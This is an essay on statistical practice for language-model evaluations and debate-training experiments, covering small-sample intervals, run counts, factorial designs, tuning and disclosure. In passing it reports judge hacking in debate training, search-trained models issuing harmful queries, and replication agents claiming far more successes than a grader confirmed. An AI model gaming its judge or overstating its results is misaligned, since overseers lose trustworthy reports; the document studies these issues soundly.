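The textbook 95% interval for a fixed model's accuracy is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the share of N questions the model answered correctly. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this formula when N is large. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the interval is too narrow on small tests. In its simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bootstrap intervals also did poorly.

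The problem is most obvious when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If a judge gets 20 out of 20 right, the textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if there were no uncertainty. The Wilson interval, which adjusts for small samples, starts at 84%. A simple Bayesian interval, which treats every accuracy as equally likely beforehand, is almost the same. The "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval starts at 83%. It is guaranteed to contain the true accuracy at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary, so Bowyer and colleagues prefer the other two. In Fleming's replication, where the judge was right in 33 of 40 debates, the Wilson interval is 68% to 91%.

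The simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian method, because they drew the true accuracies from the same distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulations with other distributions, and the Bayesian method still generally did at least as well as the textbook formula.

Bowyer and colleagues' advice seems to conflict with *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which recommends the textbook approach and considers bootstrapping mostly unnecessary. But that paper assumes many questions, and with thousands of independent questions the methods give nearly identical intervals. The disagreement matters more for grouped data. With few groups, Bowyer and colleagues found that even the standard correction for questions that share a passage left intervals too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the groups worked well. An experiment with 19 human judges could have the same problem.

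Measures such as F1 are not simple averages, so the textbook formula for a confidence interval doesn't apply to them. A Bayesian interval for F1 comes from drawing many plausible sets of proportions for the four kinds of verdict (right and wrong approvals, right and wrong rejections) and calculating F1 for each set.

When two models answer the same small set of questions, their results may differ on so few that the experiment can detect only a very lopsided difference. With 40 questions and 15% disagreement, for example, the results differ on six. An exact test gives p = 0.03 if all six favour the same model and p = 0.22 if five do.

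### What three runs can support

Three runs per method is a common compromise when training is expensive. The table shows how well a t-test detects differences between methods with three, five and ten runs each, using the standard deviation between runs as the unit of difference. The detection rates come from simulations by Colas and colleagues with normally distributed scores.

| Runs per method | Typical 95% margin for the difference | Chance of detecting a difference of 1 | Chance of detecting a difference of 2 |
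|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±2.3 | 16% | 47% |
| 5 | ±1.5 | 28% | 79% |
| 10 | ±0.9 | 56% | 99% |

With three runs per group, Welch's t-test detects a difference of 2σ only 37% of the time. It has less power than the standard t-test because it doesn't assume that both groups have equal spreads. Seven runs in total, as in the Google DeepMind debate experiment, would detect a true 2.1-point lead about 60% of the time if σ were 1 point.

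Verma calls a 5-point gain from three runs "suggestive" in one place and "defensible" in another. If σ is 5 points, three runs would detect such a gain only 16% of the time, so "suggestive" is more accurate. The gains that did reach significance would also tend to be overestimates, because lucky runs are more likely to pass the test.

Three runs have a nearly 80% chance of detecting a difference of about three standard deviations, so they are enough for differences that large or larger. The 20.8-point lead that Yu and colleagues found is well above this threshold. Three runs can also give strong evidence that training is unreliable, as when they score 81%, 24% and 86%. Three similar scores are only weak evidence that it is reliable.

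A study that runs each of several methods three times can compare them more precisely by estimating one standard deviation from all the runs. With two methods, the t value for the difference is 2.78. With five methods (15 runs), it falls to 2.23, and the margin for each comparison shrinks from 2.3 to 1.8 standard deviations. This assumes that every method has a similar standard deviation, so the margin would be misleading if one method sometimes collapsed and the others never did.

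## Which choices to vary and what to disclose

Repeating a training run with new seeds shows how much a result varies under one recipe, but not whether it depends on that recipe. In sensitivity reporting, researchers test for that dependence by repeating the comparison with other choices that a competent team could reasonably have made, and they report which conclusions still hold.

A conclusion can hold even when the scores change a lot. In *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, a second judge gave very different scores but ranked all six systems in the same order. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (2026) compared 20 models, and none moved more than two places under a new judge. But in *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), a second judge changed the order of two models in one comparison but not in another. Close results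 are the most likely to change, and the reported gains from debate training are only a few points.

These studies only had to rescore finished answers, whereas trying another judge in debate training requires new training runs.

### Five choices to vary first

| Choice | Two reasonable versions | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and its prompt | A weak judge with a basic prompt, or a stronger one with a careful prompt | Whether debate beats the baseline at all |
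| Critique length | At most 50 words, or at most 500 | Whether accuracy rises or collapses |
| Turn order | The critic or the proposer speaks last | Whether the judge keeps accepting correct proposals |
| Learning rate | The baseline's rate, or a quarter of it | Whether debate prevents judge hacking or only delays it |
| Task difficulty | The model solves most problems at the start, or fails many | Whether the critic gains more from real mistakes or invented ones |

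The first row combines two choices, which a team should separate if it has the resources. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), a multilingual study of model judges, found that the average effect of changing the prompt was smaller than the differences in how individual judges responded to the change. A prompt tuned for one judge may therefore not help another.

### Testing five choices in 16 runs

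Five choices with two versions each make 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but a team can train half of them and still learn most of what it wants to know. It can label the versions of each choice 0 and 1 and train only the combinations with an even number of 1s. These 16 combinations consist of one with no 1s, ten with two, and five with four.

Eight of the 16 runs have short critiques and eight have long ones. Within each group, every other choice is split four and four, so a better judge or an easier task raises both groups' average results equally. The difference between the two averages is the main effect of critique length. The same 16 runs also give the main effects of the other four choices. If the run-to-run standard deviation is σ, each main effect has a standard error of σ/2, as in any comparison between two groups of eight runs.

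The more common approach is to start from one configuration and change one choice at a time. That takes only six configurations, but would take 48 runs if each comparison used eight runs per configuration. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) describes this as a sensible start when there are many settings and little time, but notes that it can't detect interactions, where the effect of one choice depends on another.

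In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate led consultancy by 14.0 points. Using a stronger judge reduced that lead by 10.7 points, and using a simpler prompt instead reduced it by 6.7. Someone who had tested only these separate changes might have added the reductions and predicted that debate would trail by 3.4 points with both. It actually led by 1.9. The 5.3-point error is about 1.8 standard errors if the four results are independent, so it is likely but not certain that the two changes interact.

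Here the shortcut would have been too pessimistic. It could also miss a failure that occurs only when two choices are combined. For example, training might work with long critiques and a strong judge, or with short critiques and a weak judge, but fail with long critiques and a weak judge. Four of the 16 runs would test that last combination.

Running only half the combinations makes some effects impossible to tell apart, which statisticians call aliasing. In this design, the experimenter can't distinguish a main effect from the interaction among the other four choices, or a two-way interaction from the interaction among the other three. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) gives the usual justification, that main effects and two-way interactions tend to be the largest. That assumption would fail if a collapse needed three particular settings at once. Aliasing is riskier in smaller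 designs. With three choices in four runs, each main effect is aliased with a two-way interaction (*Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs*, 2019).

Astrophysicists tested the method on their own simulations in *Comparing Simulated Emission from Molecular Clouds Using Experimental Design* (2014). They ran all 16 combinations of four choices, then repeated the analysis with only eight of them. The important effects kept their signs and relative sizes but became less statistically significant.

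A debate experiment would need more than 16 runs. Estimating the average, the five main effects and the ten two-way interactions uses all 16 results and leaves none for estimating σ, so the team should repeat one combination perhaps four more times. The baseline needs another eight runs to cover only three of the choices, because it has no critic and so critique length and turn order don't apply. The total is 28 runs, or $7,000 at the earlier figure of $250 each.

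### Can one run per setting replace repeated seeds?

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained language models to answer questions with a search engine. The trained models still refused most harmful requests, but when a short prompt made them search before they could refuse, they sent far more harmful queries than the original models, and a safety score for the queries fell by up to about 69%.

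The team trained each of the 16 combinations of four models, two learning algorithms and two search set-ups with one seed. They argue that the consistent results amount to "cross-condition replication".

This is a good argument for the general claim. If training had no effect and the 16 results were independent, the chance of all of them getting worse would be 1 in 65,536. They aren't fully independent, because they share training questions, a reward and a safety judge. If only the four starting models count as separate evidence, the chance rises to 1 in 16, but the drops are also large.

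Spreading runs over settings is also efficient. With S settings and n runs of each,

> variance of the overall average = setting variance/S + run variance/(Sn)

Sixteen settings with one run each give a more precise average than four settings with four runs each, unless the settings make no difference to the results.

The argument doesn't extend to comparisons between the settings. Yang and colleagues found that GRPO made searches more harmful than PPO did, and suggested this is because GRPO gives every word in an attempt equal credit. But their GRPO runs also used half the learning rate and allowed four searches instead of two. Three of the models were Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and the fourth was a Llama model with 3 billion, so the experiment can't separate the effects of model family and size. One run per setting also can't show how often a setting fails.

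The paper's proposed remedy has less support. It adds a penalty when the model's internal state resembles the one that precedes harmful searches. The team reports results for only two models, both trained with GRPO, so the 16 configurations don't replicate the remedy's effect. A control that penalised a random direction brought no improvement, but the penalty never took effect on any of 30,016 training queries, so the control was in practice another run without a penalty.

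### Tuning the baseline as carefully as the method

Suppose two methods are equally good, and each one's score has a standard deviation of 3 points across reasonable settings. A team that tries 20 settings for its own method and three for the baseline, then reports the best score for each, will show a lead of about 3 points on average. Running more seeds at the chosen settings would only make this misleading lead look more certain.

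An example from graphics-processor programming shows how much it can matter to tune both sides of a comparison equally. In *From 80x to 385x* (2026), the author applied every relevant optimisation to both the new program and its rival, which made the rival two to three times faster. The new program was still faster, but comparing it with the untuned rival would have overstated its lead by a factor of two to three.

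Equal effort is harder to define for debate, which has extra settings such as critique length and the critic's prompt. One solution is to tune both methods with the same total compute and show how the best result improves as more configurations are tried, so that readers can compare the methods at any tuning budget. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) does this for four optimisers, using 100 configurations of each, and also reports how often configurations fail. Work on prompts should count towards the same budget, since the MATS team put more work into its debate prompts than its consultancy prompts.

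### Choosing after seeing the results

When a team picks the best of several prompts or checkpoints, part of the winning score is usually luck. For example, say a team tests eight debate prompts on 100 questions each, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 70%. Each score has a standard error of 4.6 points, so the best of the eight will average about 76.5% if the scores are independent. If all the prompts are tested on the same questions and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the inflation falls from 6.5 points to 4.6. A baseline tested with only one prompt is not inflated in this way.

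Testing the chosen prompt or checkpoint on new questions removes the part of the inflation that comes from the questions.

Testing on new questions doesn't correct for a lucky training run, so a team that chose its learning rate or word limit based on single runs has to retrain with new seeds, as Forkel and colleagues did in Hanabi.

Deciding when to stop adding runs creates a similar problem. If a team checks its results at five evenly spaced points and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, it will find a statistically significant difference about 14% of the time when no real difference exists.

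Researchers can also choose their hypothesis after seeing the data. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, recommend preregistration, which separates predictions from explanations invented afterwards. They cite a psychology project that repeated 100 studies and got a significant result in the original direction for only 36%, with effects half as large as the originals on average. Researchers who preregister can still explore the data, as long as the paper labels the exploration.

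### A minimum report

| What to publish | What a reader can then check |
|---|---|
| Settings tried and compute used for each method | Whether the baseline had an equal chance |
| Every run, including pilots and failures | How often the recipe works |
| A stopping rule written before the first run | Whether the team stopped at a lucky moment |
| All prompts tried, including discarded ones | How much selection could have inflated the score |
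| Results for each question, run and judge | Paired comparisons and correlations between answers |
| Code, or a full record of settings, model versions, transcripts and verdicts | What the team actually did |

Disclosing most of this takes little work, since the team already has the files. Per-question results would be especially useful. Outsiders currently have to guess how strongly repeated answers to the same question were correlated, and the uncertainty in the Google DeepMind team's 2.1-point lead depends partly on that correlation.

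Releasing incomplete code isn't enough. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, used an AI system to check 100 papers from the machine-learning conference. Authors had released code for 87, but the system found code producing every result it traced in only eight papers. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the discrepancies it reported and judged 10% to be wrong or trivial.

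Such checks are cheap enough to run before publication. In *ReproRepo* (2026), AI agents read papers and their code without running the code. In around 90% of papers, one agent found at least one problem that users had reported, judged by a fairly loose matching standard, for less than $2 per paper. Authors can also correct misunderstandings. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an audit of 133 results from 36 papers. The audit raised 20 issues, and the authors responded with revised code, missing materials and explanations.

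### Cost, retired models and private data

The 16-run design will be too expensive for some teams. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article, an audit of prominent machine-learning papers put the median cost of fully reproducing one at about $8,900, with 17 papers above $100,000. A team that can afford only one run can still publish its failures, prompts and per-question results, and limit its claim to what that run can show. Smaller models can provide some evidence about sensitivity, though their interactions may differ from those of large models.

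Developers also retire models. Another Chinese article, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), reports that four papers in the same audit relied on models already offline. A later team can use saved transcripts to try a new judge on old debates, but nobody can repeat training against a judge that no longer exists. If the debaters and one of the two judges in a sensitivity design have public weights, half of the runs will remain repeatable.

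Private data is a better reason to withhold questions than to withhold results, because a developer can replace each question with a number and still publish which answers were right. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes four levels of disclosure to balance openness against commercial secrecy and the risk of spreading dangerous information. Restricted access lets fewer people look for mistakes than publication does, but it is much better than no access.

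### Is reliable benchmarking affordable at all?

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) raise a more fundamental objection in *Position*. They ran each of eight standard reinforcement learning algorithms about 334,000 times on each of 14 classic tasks, and treated the results as the algorithms' true performance. They then drew small samples from these runs to see how an ordinary experiment would perform. With all tasks weighted equally, bootstrap intervals were reliable only with about 100 seeds per algorithm and task. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds. Influential papers often use one to five, so the team estimates that reliable intervals would need at least 20 to 50 times more compute.

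These numbers don't transfer directly to debate, because the team was ranking eight algorithms across 14 tasks, with intervals corrected for 112 simultaneous comparisons. That setup probably explains much of the disagreement with Agarwal and colleagues, who found ten runs per game enough on Atari. Comparing debate with one baseline is simpler, and the earlier estimates ranged from six to 99 runs per method. At the upper end, though, the objection holds, because few teams will pay for 198 runs to confirm a 2-point lead.

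Jordan and colleagues also argue that ranking methods doesn't explain why a method works. Of the 144 empirical papers they surveyed, 91% compared performance and 35% included scientific testing, their term for controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. When only one run is possible, they suggest saving its state partway through, changing one component, training briefly, measuring the effect, and then returning to the saved state.

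Branching from a saved run would be a good way to test the cause of judge hacking in debate training, at a fraction of the cost of a new benchmark. A team could save a run just before the judge starts rejecting correct proposals, then continue it for 20 steps with short critiques, with long ones, and with a critic that no longer learns. All the branches would share the same random variation up to the save, so comparing them would be more precise than comparing separate runs. The result would apply only to that saved model, so a team would need several saved runs to generalise.

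### Replication by a critical second team

Navaie wants alignment researchers to adopt adversarial replication by several teams, arguing that a safety claim should survive serious attempts to refute it. In a pilot review of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its central claim, though the 95% interval for the true rate extends to 28%. This measure is too pessimistic, because a new paper can't cite replications that are done later, such as Fleming's rerun of debate. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations.

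For debate, a second team could take the code and look for reasonable settings that reverse the conclusion. Both teams should agree beforehand which settings count as reasonable and how many the second team may try. Otherwise the second team could search until it found a chance failure, which is the same selection problem in the other direction.

Replicators also disagree with each other. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day public event in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 conference papers. Automated judging found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23%. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and reviewers later overturned some of the refutations.

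### Can AI agents do the replication?

In *RECLAIM* (September 2026), Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues tested four AI agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. They chose one result from each paper for the agents to reproduce, and set a tolerance and a computing budget. Each agent tried each paper once, and a separate model graded the attempt from its logs rather than from the agent's own report.

| What the authors had released | Best agent | All four agents |
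|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% | 22% for this and the next row combined |
| Code and data, so the agent had to train the model | 27% | |
| No code, so the agent had to write it | 15% | 10% |

The "best agent" figures also come from choosing after seeing the results. If all four agents had the same 10% chance of success without code, the best of them would reach about 15% by luck. With about 33 papers per row, even the 41% figure has an interval of roughly 26% to 58%. The clearest finding is that agents do worse without code.

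The test left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so it doesn't measure the best agents available. Specialised training may also improve replication. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) reports that a 27-billion-parameter agent trained to replicate papers outperformed Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on papers it had not trained on. A human researcher tried to reproduce 255 papers and succeeded with 162 (64%), according to The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*. Those were different papers with different standards, and a person can spend far longer on each.

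Agents' own verdicts were unreliable. Across 400 attempts, they claimed 128 successes, while the grader found 73. One agent claimed 43 successes when the grader found 10, but another claimed 19 when the grader found 27. A failed attempt is also weak evidence against a paper. In 76 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but got a number outside the tolerance. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell how many of these misses came from the agent and how many from the seed or hardware.

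Debate training would be among the harder cases. At the benchmark's price of $2 per hour for a high-end graphics processor, a $250 run takes 125 hours, more than the test's limit of 96. Only one of 48 attempts succeeded on the papers that needed the most compute. The average failed attempt used 29% of its budget, so more compute alone wouldn't have fixed most failures.

Each confirmed reproduction still costs only about $66. Of the 73 successful attempts, 58 ran the paper's own main script, compared with 160 of the 299 failed ones. An oversight team that releases a working script therefore makes it more likely that an agent could complete a set of sensitivity runs, though a person or a separate grader would have to check the logs before anyone relied on the results.
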